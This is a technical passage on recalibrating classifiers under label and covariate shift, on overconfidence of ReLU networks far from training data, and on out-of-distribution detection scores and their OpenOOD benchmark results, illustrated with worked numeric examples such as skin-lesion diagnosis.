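Suppose the skin classifier gives a lesion an 80% probability of melanoma, and melanomas made up 10% of its training data but make up 1% of the lesions at a new clinic. The ratio of new to old frequency is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 for melanoma and 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for everything else. Multiplying each probability by its ratio gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22, so the corrected probability of melanoma is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.22), or about 27%. A harmless diagnosis is now more likely, though a doctor may still want a biopsy at 27%.

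Any error in the original probability carries over to the corrected one. If lesions given an 80% probability of melanoma were melanomas only 60% of the time in the training distribution, the correct probability at the new clinic would be 12%, not 27%.

The new frequencies are often unknown, and counting the classifier's labels gives the wrong answer. In the earlier confusion matrix, the classifier called 80% of melanomas and 2.3% of harmless lesions melanoma. At the new clinic it would therefore give that label to 3.1% of lesions, although only 1% are melanomas. The method of Lipton and colleagues works backwards from the known error rates. If a share $\pi'$ of the lesions are melanomas, then

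$$0.80\,\pi' + 0.023\,(1 - \pi') = 0.031$$

and solving for $\pi'$ gives about 1%. (Grouping all harmless lesions together in this way assumes that moles and keratoses keep their old proportions to each other.)

The expectation-maximisation (EM) method uses the probabilities instead of the labels. It starts with the training frequencies, corrects every probability with the formula above, averages the corrected probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats until they stop changing. Suppose a calibrated classifier was trained on equal numbers of melanomas and moles and always gives a melanoma probability of either 80% or 20%. At a clinic, it gives 80% to 26 of 100 lesions and 20% to the other 74. The estimated share of melanomas is 36% after one round, 27% after two and 22% after three, and eventually settles at 10%.

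Zhang and colleagues, whose paper on label shift sets out the conditions for EM, propose a method that depends less on calibration. It first counts the labels of the classifier's most confident answers. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, correcting each answer with the label frequencies counted so far and adding the resulting label to the count. They report better estimates than EM on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. The method needs a classifier whose most confident answers are almost always correct, so it is better suited to classifying digits than to distinguishing melanomas from moles.

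All these corrections assume that $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each category, has not changed. This may not hold at a screening clinic that sees melanomas at an earlier stage than the hospital that supplied the training pictures. The clinic's melanomas would be smaller and paler as well as rarer, and adjusting the category frequencies would not account for the difference in appearance.

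### Recalibrating under covariate shift

The usual correction for covariate shift fits the temperature after giving more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new inputs. Each example's weight is $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, the ratio of how often such an input occurs in the new setting to how often it occurs in the training distribution. The fitted temperature can be very unstable. If one blurred picture among 1,000 held-out examples gets a weight of 1,000 and the others get about 1 each, that picture accounts for half of the total weight. No weighting of the held-out examples can represent new inputs that never occur in the training distribution.

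Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, point out that a classifier can stay calibrated under covariate shift without any correction. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to equal numbers of sharp and blurred pictures, and classifies 90% of the sharp ones and 70% of the blurred ones correctly. It is right 80% of the time overall, so it is calibrated. If the share of blurred pictures at this confidence then rises to three quarters, it is right only 75% of the time. But if it had classified 80% of each kind correctly, a change in their proportions would not have affected its calibration.

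Dong and colleagues prove the general condition. Let $s$ be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives an input. The rate at which each category $k$ occurs among inputs with the list $s$ stays the same after a covariate shift if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{train}}(x \mid s)}\left[P(Y = k \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{new}}(x \mid s)}\left[P(Y = k \mid x)\right]$$

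The two groups of inputs may look quite different, as long as the average true probability is the same in both.

Their method trains the classifier to meet this condition, using labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new setting. A second output layer on the same features estimates $P(Y = k \mid x)$. The method groups inputs to which the classifier assigns similar probabilities. Within each group, it compares the second layer's average estimate for the training inputs with its average for the new inputs, and adds the difference to the loss.

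In the hardest test, small networks trained on handwritten digits classified photographs of house numbers. One network had an ECE of 61.9% without correction, 61.3% after temperature scaling and 21.5% with the new method. The best earlier method reached 23.7%, so the new method improved on it by only 2.2 percentage points. A version that used labels from the house-number photographs reached about 1%. On a milder shift between two collections of handwritten digits, with house numbers also in the training data, the new method reduced the ECE from 22.9% to 8.1%.

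An ECE of 21.5% is still too high for most uses. One possible reason is that the second output layer learns from labels in the old setting only, so its estimates for house numbers can be wrong in the same way as the classifier's own. The method also requires retraining and unlabelled inputs from each new setting, and a hospital would not have those inputs on the day it installed a new camera. It assumes that $P(Y \mid x)$ stays the same, so it does not cover the ruler beside an ambiguous lesion. It also does little to improve accuracy, which rose by 1.65 percentage points for the network above and fell slightly for some others.

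### Confidence far from the training data

When an input belongs to an unknown class, no correction of this kind can help, because every available label is wrong. Softmax still divides all the probability among the known labels, so the least confident output a three-label classifier can give is 33% for each. The network may also never have learned the features that distinguish the new class, and then it is unlikely to give even that output.

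For one common type of network, inputs very far from the training data tend to get nearly 100% confidence. Hein and colleagues proved this in 2019 for networks built from linear layers and ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function, and the logit of category $k$ is

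$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + b_k$$

for some fixed $v_k$ and $b_k$. Now take a direction $u$ and move away from the origin along it, so that $x = tu$ with $t$ increasing. A finite network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own pattern of units that are on and off, and the line crosses each region at most once. Beyond some distance, therefore, no unit switches again. From there on, the difference between the logits of categories $i$ and $j$ is

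$$z_i - z_j = t\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot u + (b_i - b_j)$$

Let $i$ be the category for which $v_i \cdot u$ is largest. Its lead over every other category then grows in proportion to $t$, and its probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{-(z_i - z_j)}}$$

approaches 1. With two categories, a slope difference of 0.5 and equal offsets, the confidence is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. The exceptions are directions in which two categories tie for the largest slope. These are rare unless the network gives two categories the same $v_k$ throughout a region.

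Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence far from the training data. At a temperature of 10, an input must be about ten times as far away to get the same confidence as without scaling. A last-layer Laplace approximation, which treats the last layer's weights as uncertain, can do better. Far away, the features grow in proportion to the input's distance, and so do both the mean and the standard deviation of the logit difference. With two categories, the average probability then approaches $\Phi(m/s)$ instead of 1, where $m$ and $s$ are the rates at which the mean and the standard deviation grow. If $m$ is twice $s$, the confidence levels off at about 98%, so the classifier can still be overconfident.

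The proof has little bearing on the unfamiliar inputs that matter most in practice. Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data. A picture of an unknown skin disease may be as close to the training pictures as a familiar mole is, so overconfidence about it would have to come from features it shares with those pictures rather than from distance. The proof also does not cover networks that rescale their features to a fixed length, as many recent designs do, because their logits cannot grow without limit.

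### What labelled examples leave open

More generally, a classifier may fail on unfamiliar inputs because any set of training examples fits many rules, and those rules give different results for inputs outside the set.

Suppose three yes-or-no attributes describe a lesion: dark, large and irregular. There are 2³ = 8 possible descriptions and 2⁸ = 256 rules that sort them into melanoma and mole. If a classifier has seen the correct labels for five descriptions, 2³ = 8 rules still fit. For each of the three remaining descriptions, four of these rules give "melanoma" and four give "mole", so the five examples are no evidence about the other three unless the classifier prefers some rules to others. The essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* calculates that 40 such attributes allow about a trillion descriptions and two to the trillionth power rules, and concludes that a learner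 can only consider very regular rules.

Every practical learner is biased towards some rules over others, usually smooth or simple ones, and this is why classifiers work on new inputs from the training distribution. The bias also determines how they classify inputs from outside that distribution, but it may not match what people meant by the category. In a well-known AI safety thought experiment, a system learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and then encounters a microscopic model of a smiling face. "A person who is smiling" and "a smile-shaped object" both fit every training picture, so the learner's bias determines whether it classifies the model as happy.

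Greater intelligence does not obviously solve this problem. A capable system could easily tell the tiny model from a real face, but it might still not know whether the model belongs in the category. The smile of someone with severe facial burns also differs from the training pictures, yet it should count. A system could ask a person about either case, but only if its features registered that the case was unusual.

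One proposed remedy is to penalise a classifier for the amount of input space it assigns to known categories, so that it draws tight boundaries around its examples and labels everything else unknown. It is hard to choose the space in which to measure that amount. In raw pixel space, a photograph of a mole can be closer to a photograph of a different lesion than to a slightly brighter photograph of the same mole. Boundaries in a learned feature space may be more sensible, but an image of a dog whose learned features match a cat's would still fall inside the boundary for cats.

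The main reply to the argument is that networks no longer learn categories from a few examples alone. A network first trained on a wide range of pictures and text already has features for many human concepts, so a few examples may be enough to pick out the intended one. There is good evidence that this training helps networks make many useful distinctions, including those between most of the flowers in the tests by Ghosh and colleagues. But coverage is uneven. In the hardest test by Rayeed and colleagues, most vision-language models could not tell similar-looking animals apart by their markings. The extractors in the study of satellite images had also been trained on large collections, but their classifiers were still confidently wrong under cloud.

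Even a network that has a feature for the right concept may not rely on that feature alone. Suppose one feature is 1 for a smiling person and another is 1 for a smile-shaped object, and every positive training example has both while every negative example has neither. If the last layer starts with equal weights on the two features, the weights will stay equal during training because the features always have the same value. With a weight of 3 on each and an offset of −3, a smiling person gets a logit of 3, or a probability of 95%, and a picture with neither feature gets 5%. A microscopic smiley face has only the second feature, so it gets a logit of 0, or 50%. Adding a few pictures of smile-shaped objects, labelled as negatives, would correct this, but only if someone thinks to include them.

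If a model accepts written descriptions, a user can also specify a category in words, such as "a living person who is smiling". This works only if the model connects the words to the right features, which the models in the earlier tests of similar categories often failed to do.

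## Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Softmax gives every input a known label, so rejecting an unknown class requires a separate detector. Almost all detectors compute a score for each input and flag inputs that score below a threshold. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) set the threshold using only familiar inputs, so that the detector accepts a high share of them, often 95%. With 1,000 held-out familiar inputs, a 95% acceptance rate puts the threshold just above the 50th lowest score.

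The threshold fixes the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags by mistake, but not the share of unfamiliar inputs that it lets through. The false alarms may fall mostly on one category. In the test set of 10,000 lesions, a threshold that accepts 95% flags 500. If 300 of these were melanomas, the detector would flag 30% of the 1,000 melanomas in the set.

Many detectors have further settings to choose. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, object that most earlier studies of such detectors tuned these settings on the same type of unfamiliar input they tested on. A user who doesn't know which types of unfamiliar input will occur cannot do this.

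### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, or maximum softmax probability. It can work even when the confidence is far too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a digit classifier that was very confident about random noise, but its confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits got even higher confidence.

Confidence measures how clearly one known label beats the others, so it is low for familiar inputs that fit two labels. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this matters more as the number of categories grows. ImageNet has many categories that look alike, and a classifier may spread its probability among them even for an ordinary picture. They propose using the largest logit as the score instead. This also works when a picture can have several correct labels, where softmax does not apply.

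Liu and colleagues use all the logits. They define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -T \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

and use $-E(x)$ as the score, so that familiar inputs should score higher. $T$ is a temperature, usually 1, and the score is then the log-sum-exp of the logits. It is never below the largest logit and never more than $\ln K$ above it.

Suppose a classifier with three categories receives a familiar but ambiguous input and two inputs of unknown classes.

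| Input | Logits | Confidence | Largest logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, ambiguous | 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 10.7 |
| Unknown, weak match | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Unknown, strong match | 12, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 12 | 12.0 |

Confidence ranks the ambiguous input as the least familiar of the three inputs. The largest logit and the log-sum-exp both correctly rank it as more familiar than the weak match. But all three scores rank the strong match as the most familiar. This happens when an unknown input has the features the network uses to recognise a known class.

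The difference between confidence and energy follows from the definition of softmax:

$$\ln(\text{confidence}) = \max_k z_k - \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar picture and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the log-sum-exps were 11.19 and 7.11.

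Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of familiar ones. This argument is weaker than the example because the training loss does not directly determine the energy. Adding the same number to every logit of an input changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities, so the loss stays the same. Familiar inputs usually have larger logits, which is useful, but ordinary training does not guarantee this.

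Energy can also rate flat logits as more familiar than logits with a clear maximum. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that unfamiliar inputs often give flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values for the other categories. With 1,000 categories, an input whose logits are all 5 has a log-sum-exp of 11.9, while an input with one logit of 11 and the rest at 0 has only 11.0. The paper's own score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which is 0 for the first input and 11 for the second. In the table above, LogitGap is 5, 4 and 12, so it also fails on the strong match.

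The order of the logits can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 100 correctly classified examples of one category. Another category came second in 80 of them, a third category came third in 75, and a fourth came last in 80. An unfamiliar input may get the same top label without reproducing this order. The method finds the usual order for each label, trains a new classifier to follow it, and penalises inputs that depart from it. However, it fits the weights of its score to validation data that include OOD inputs, so it needs some examples of what it should detect.

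Another approach measures curvature, or how quickly the slope of a function changes. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the curvature of the training loss around a network's weights. On CIFAR-10, its largest value was about 6 times as high for near-OOD inputs as for ID inputs, and 17 times as high for far-OOD inputs. Computing this for every input takes too long, so their detector, FOLD, uses the curvature of the log-sum-exp with respect to the features. If $w_k$ are the last layer's weights for category $k$, the total curvature is

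$$\sum_k p_k \|w_k\|^2 - \Big\|\sum_k p_k w_k\Big\|^2$$

This is close to 0 when one category has nearly all the probability, and larger when the probability is split between categories with different weights. On its own it would make the same errors as confidence, since the ambiguous input in the table would look unfamiliar and the strong match familiar. FOLD first partly evens out the length of the features, which can change the ranking. To choose how much, it masks logits of familiar inputs to imitate unfamiliar ones.

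### Scores from the features

Feature scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. The most common is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if it is large compared with the usual spread in that direction. The detector first computes the mean features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread around these means. As *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) sets out for features of text, the score of an input with features $\phi(x)$ is then

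$$s(x) = -\min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within each class. An input that differs from the nearest class mean by 2 in only the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, while the same difference in only the second gives 16.

The version in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also changes the input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, and combines distances from several layers of the network using fitted weights. Fitting those weights requires examples of both inputs to accept and inputs to reject.

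The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that feature vectors often vary too much in length to fit this assumption, which helps to explain why the score works well with some networks and badly with others. Dividing each feature vector by its length consistently improved the results across 44 networks. However, this discards information, because length can itself differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

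Plain Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD inputs, according to *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). The proposed remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance. Let $d_c(x)$ be the squared distance to class $c$, and let $d_0(x)$ be the squared distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all training examples regardless of class. The score is

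$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_c\,\left[d_c(x) - d_0(x)\right]$$

Features that vary in the same way in every class contribute equally to the class distance and the background distance, so subtracting one from the other cancels them. Suppose such features add 110 to the squared distance of a familiar input and 100 to that of an unfamiliar one, while the features that distinguish classes add 2 and 9 respectively. The plain distances are 112 and 109, so the unfamiliar input looks slightly closer. If the distinguishing features add 2 to the background distance of each input, the relative distances are 0 and 7, and the unfamiliar input is correctly ranked as farther away. But the method can only identify irrelevant features from ID data, and a feature that varies in the same way in all known classes may be the one that distinguishes an unknown class.

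Nearest-neighbour detection stores the features of the training examples and compares each new input with them. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines the score as the input's distance to its $k$-th nearest stored example. The method does not assume that the features follow any particular distribution. Suppose a class has two groups of members, with features near −5 and 5, so that its mean is 0. An input at 0 is as close to the mean as possible, but its nearest-neighbour distance is about 5, which shows that it is far from every member of the class.

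The choice of $k$ matters most for rare classes. With $k = 1$, a single odd training example makes any input near it look familiar. With $k = 50$, a typical case of a disease with only 20 training examples will look unfamiliar, because at least 30 of its 50 nearest neighbours must belong to other classes.

Some methods combine features and logits. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures the length $r$ of the part of an input's features that lies outside them. It treats this length as the logit of an extra category and computes the softmax probability of that category:

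$$p_{\text{extra}} = \frac{e^{\alpha r}}{e^{\alpha r} + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ makes the average extra logit on the training examples equal to their average largest logit. If the strong match in the table above had an extra logit of 14, its $p_{\text{extra}}$ would be 88%. If the ambiguous input had an extra logit of 10, its $p_{\text{extra}}$ would be 33%. ViM would then rank the two inputs correctly.

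This works only if part of the unknown input's features lies outside the main directions. No feature score can detect an input whose features match those of a known class, as the dogs' features matched the cats' in the earlier experiment by Li and colleagues. Combining a feature score with the logits does not solve this problem, because the logits are computed from the same features.

### Training the network to detect unfamiliar inputs

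Changing the training can give the network features that it would not otherwise learn. Outlier exposure adds pictures from outside the known classes and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all labels when it sees them. Li and colleagues give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\left[-\ln p_y(x)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x')\right]$$

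where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. With three classes, the outlier term is 2.03 if the network gives an outlier probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and reaches its minimum of 1.10 if it gives a third to each. After training, the detector can use the network's confidence as its score.

This loss does not control the size of the logits. An outlier with logits of 10, 10 and 10 satisfies it perfectly, but has a log-sum-exp of 11.1, more than the ambiguous known input above. An energy detector would accept it. Liu and colleagues therefore train on the energy itself, with one limit for familiar inputs and another for outliers:

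$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\right]$$

If $m_{\text{in}}$ is −20 and $m_{\text{out}}$ is −5, a familiar input with an energy of −11 adds 81 to the loss, and an outlier with an energy of −7 adds 4. The loss is zero when all familiar inputs are at −20 or below and all outliers are at −5 or above. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes this method, which directly controls the energy gap, from outlier exposure, which only makes the probabilities uniform.

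Both methods depend on the choice of outliers. For their CIFAR networks, Liu and colleagues used a collection of 80 million small pictures from the web, after removing those that also appeared in CIFAR. Such a collection covers many everyday objects but may contain nothing like a rare skin disease. Li and colleagues found that training a network to be uncertain about a wide range of pictures can also make it less accurate on familiar objects that look different from usual.

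A developer can instead label the outliers "none of these" and use the probability of that label to detect unfamiliar inputs. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to porcupines. The extra class is therefore least dependable for near-OOD inputs, unless the developer has collected examples of them.

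Synthetic outliers avoid the need to collect any. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, make them by mixing the features $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two training examples from different classes:

$$h_{\text{mixed}} = \lambda h_i + (1 - \lambda) h_j, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

BootOOD relies on a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means lie at about the same distance from a common centre and at equal angles to each other. A mixture of features from two classes therefore lies closer to the centre than either class does. The midpoint between two class means is 50% as far from the centre as the means themselves when there are three classes, and about 70% as far when there are 100. BootOOD trains an additional output layer to recognise that mixed features lie closer to the centre, and this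 training also changes the features themselves. After training, it drops this layer and detects unfamiliar inputs with an ordinary score, such as confidence.

Wang and colleagues chose mixtures because near-OOD inputs often lie between known classes, but ambiguous familiar inputs lie there too. A mixture of mole and melanoma features may resemble a real lesion that is hard to diagnose, and training the network to treat it as unfamiliar could increase false alarms for this pair. Mixtures of cat and truck features also do not represent a dog whose features fall in the middle of the cat class.

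Other methods change the training without using outliers. Denipitiyage and colleagues describe one, LogitNorm, that keeps the length of the logit vector fixed during training, so that the network cannot reduce its loss by making the logits larger. Another, RotPred, trains the network to recognise how far a picture has been rotated as well as classify it. This encourages the network to learn features that the labels alone might not require, though these features may not distinguish a particular unknown class.

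### Density models

A density model estimates $p(x)$, how probable an input is under the training distribution, without using the labels. It seems natural to flag inputs of low density. However, a detector needs to know how much more probable the input is under some other source. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

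The density model supplies only the denominator of the last fraction. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a single, normally distributed measurement. Its standard deviation is 1, and its mean is 0 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. The exact ID density gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it scores −2 and 2 as equally suspicious. A score that falls as the measurement rises reaches 0.92, although it is useless as a model of the ID data.

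An input with high density can also be atypical. For example, a model of small colour pictures might treat the 3,072 pixel values as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The picture with the highest density is then uniform grey, with every value at 0. But almost every picture drawn from the model is noisy, because there are vastly more noisy pictures than nearly grey ones. A picture whose values have half the usual spread has a log density about 1,150 higher than that of a typical picture, but the model would almost never produce one.

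Real image models behave similarly. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), cited by Li and colleagues, found that generative models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than images of the kind they were trained on. In the best-known case, models trained on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. The house-number photographs have smoother, less varied pixels, and such models respond more to relations between neighbouring pixels than to what a picture shows.

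Density also depends on distinctions that may not matter to the user. Suppose a collection is half dogs and half cats, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that distinguishes breeds gives each cat breed 100 times the probability of each dog breed, so by this measure every dog looks much less familiar than any cat. A model that distinguished only dogs from cats would give both the same probability, but choosing that level of detail requires knowing what should count as unfamiliar.

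One proposed remedy is to flag atypical inputs, even if their density is high. A detector could measure the length of the vector of pixel values and flag the grey picture because its length is 0 instead of the usual 55 or so. But if the detector measured the average pixel value, the grey picture would look normal. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality, like density, depends on what one chooses to measure.

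### Detection with class names

A vision-language model such as CLIP turns pictures and words into lists of numbers that it can compare directly, so one can build a detector from class names without training a classifier. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) describes maximum concept matching (MCM), which computes the similarity between a picture and each known class name, applies softmax to the similarities, and uses the largest probability as the score. This is the maximum softmax probability with class names in place of a trained last layer, and it has the same weakness, because softmax divides the probability among the known names only.

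*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that its gap score detects unfamiliar inputs better than MCM if the softmax temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, that threshold is 1,998. At such temperatures all the probabilities are nearly equal and both scores rank inputs in almost the same order, so the proof is little evidence of an advantage in practice.

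Adding names of other things makes a larger difference to what the detector can measure. If $h$ is the picture's representation and $t$ that of a name, both scaled to length 1, the score is the share of the total that goes to the known names:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{known}} e^{h \cdot t/\tau}}{\sum_{t \in \text{known}} e^{h \cdot t/\tau} + \sum_{t \in \text{added}} e^{h \cdot t/\tau}}$$

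Suppose the known names are "cat" and "dog", the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, and a photograph of an airplane has similarities of 0.20 and 0.18 to them. MCM gives "cat" 88%. If "airplane" is among the added names and has a similarity of 0.28 to the photograph, the known names together get 0.04%, and the detector rejects the photograph. The model learned the name "airplane" from captions, so the developer needs no pictures of airplanes.

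Summing over the known names also helps with ambiguous inputs. MCM gives a score of only 50% to a picture with a similarity of 0.28 to both "cat" and "dog". If "airplane", which is not a known name, has a similarity of 0.18, then "cat" and "dog" together get more than 99.9%, so the detector accepts the picture even though the two animals score equally.

Using the names of the unknown classes as the added names works well in tests, but it assumes that the user already knows what will appear. The NegLabel method instead takes a large list of words, removes the known class names, and keeps the 10,000 or so words least similar to them. This avoids words that would also fit familiar pictures, but it may leave out the near-OOD classes. For the food classifier, a regional stew is too similar to the known dishes for its name to be kept. Long lists can also cause false alarms. If a familiar picture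 has a similarity of 0.25 to one known name and 0.15 to each of 10,000 added words, the known name's share is only 69%.

The list of known names can also be wrong. Adaloglou and colleagues note that official class names may be incomplete or arbitrary, and that their meaning can shift once a system is in use. Their method, ClusterMine, derives the known names from the training pictures instead. It groups pictures with similar features, finds the word in a word list that best fits each picture, and keeps the most common word in each group as a known name. The remaining words in the list become added names. If the list has no suitable word for a group, that group will get an unsuitable name.

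The meaning of "unfamiliar" is also unclear for a model trained on pictures from the web. CLIP was almost certainly trained on many pictures of airplanes, so an airplane is unfamiliar only because it is missing from the developer's list of known names, which contains "cat" and "dog". Adding "airplane" to that list would make the same picture familiar without changing the network. The detector should therefore reject whatever the list leaves out, but how well the network can recognise those inputs depends on the web data.

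Li and colleagues found that networks detected "unfamiliar" test pictures much better when their earlier training had included the collection those pictures came from. Such a result may be useful to someone who expects similar pictures, but it does not measure how the network would handle something it had never seen. Without access to the training data, a user often cannot tell whether the network had already trained on the collection used in a test.

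## How well detection of unfamiliar inputs works

Most published figures for these detectors come from a few shared benchmarks and depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the benchmark contains. For images, the usual benchmark is OpenOOD, which fixes the training data, the test sets and the split between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs so that researchers can compare methods under the same conditions. It dates from 2022, and Zhang and colleagues extended it in version 1.5.

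### How OpenOOD builds its tests

To test a detector, researchers train a classifier on one collection of pictures, then mix new pictures from that collection with pictures from another. They compute the AUROC of the detector's scores for each unfamiliar collection and average the results separately for the near and far sets.

| Familiar classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places |
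| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 (200 ImageNet categories) | SSB-hard, NINCO | Plants from iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

OpenOOD sorts its ImageNet sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by difficulty, so the lower near-OOD figures partly result from the sorting. Comparing near-OOD and far-OOD figures is more informative for the CIFAR sets, which OpenOOD sorts by content.

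OpenOOD also supplies unfamiliar pictures for choosing a method's settings. These come from TinyImageNet for the CIFAR classifiers and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet-200. The test uses different pictures, but some of them come from the same collections, so the settings are chosen with some information about part of the test.

### Results from recent papers

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, used OpenOOD to test whether changing the training loss improves detection. They trained one small network design five times with each of four losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss $-\ln p_y$, and triplet loss, which moves the features of examples from the same class together and those of different classes apart. They paired each loss with a detection score that suits it, so the results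 describe pairs of loss and score rather than losses alone.

| Familiar classes | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 0.882 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.6% | 0.889 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 0.809 | 0.805 |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.0% | 0.770 | 0.805 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 0.835 | 0.912 |
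| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.1% | 0.744 | 0.847 |

The other two losses were within three percentage points of cross-entropy on every detection average. No loss was best throughout, but cross-entropy was the most consistent. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy did no better on the far sets than on the near ones, so less familiar content is not always easier to detect.

An AUROC of 0.835 means that the detector wrongly ranks about one in six pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar input. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.835 would correspond to an FPR95 of about 60%, and an AUROC of 0.912 to about 39%.

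Newer scores for ordinary classifiers have brought moderate gains. Park and colleagues compared their curvature score, FOLD, with 13 earlier methods on four OpenOOD benchmarks, averaging over near and far sets. Maximum softmax probability, the baseline from 2016, had a mean AUROC of 0.844, and the best version of FOLD, which used a manually chosen setting, reached 0.879. With the setting chosen automatically from familiar inputs alone, FOLD's mean was 0.862, the same as for nearest-neighbour detection.

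The best method also depends on the data. ASH, which reshapes a network's features before the last layer uses them, had the lowest AUROC of all the methods on CIFAR-10 (0.774) but the highest on the full ImageNet benchmark (0.887).

Detectors based on vision-language models score higher. Adaloglou and colleagues tested six of them on a large version of CLIP, with the 1,000 ImageNet categories as the familiar classes. PLP trains a final layer on labels that CLIP assigned. PosMine is a simpler version of ClusterMine that does not group the pictures first.

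| Method | SSB | NINCOv2 | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.797 | 0.925 | 0.923 |
| PLP | 0.814 | 0.947 | 0.922 |
| NegLabel, 10,000 added words | 0.828 | 0.931 | 0.901 |
| NegLabel, 40,000 added words | 0.851 | 0.945 | 0.904 |
| PosMine | 0.854 | 0.956 | 0.921 |
| ClusterMine | 0.860 | 0.959 | 0.914 |

Every method did 9 to 13 percentage points worse on SSB than on NINCOv2. The best and worst methods differed by only 6 points on SSB and 3 on NINCOv2, so the choice of test set affected the result more than the choice of method. Using a smaller version of CLIP also lowered ClusterMine's AUROC on the original NINCO set from 0.929 to 0.842.

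An average over several test sets can hide large differences in performance. AdaNeg, which adjusts its list of added names as unfamiliar pictures arrive, had an AUROC of 0.997 on iNaturalist plants with the smaller CLIP but only 0.751 on SSB-hard. It scored higher than ClusterMine on the far sets (0.964 against 0.896) but lower on the near ones (0.767 against 0.803).

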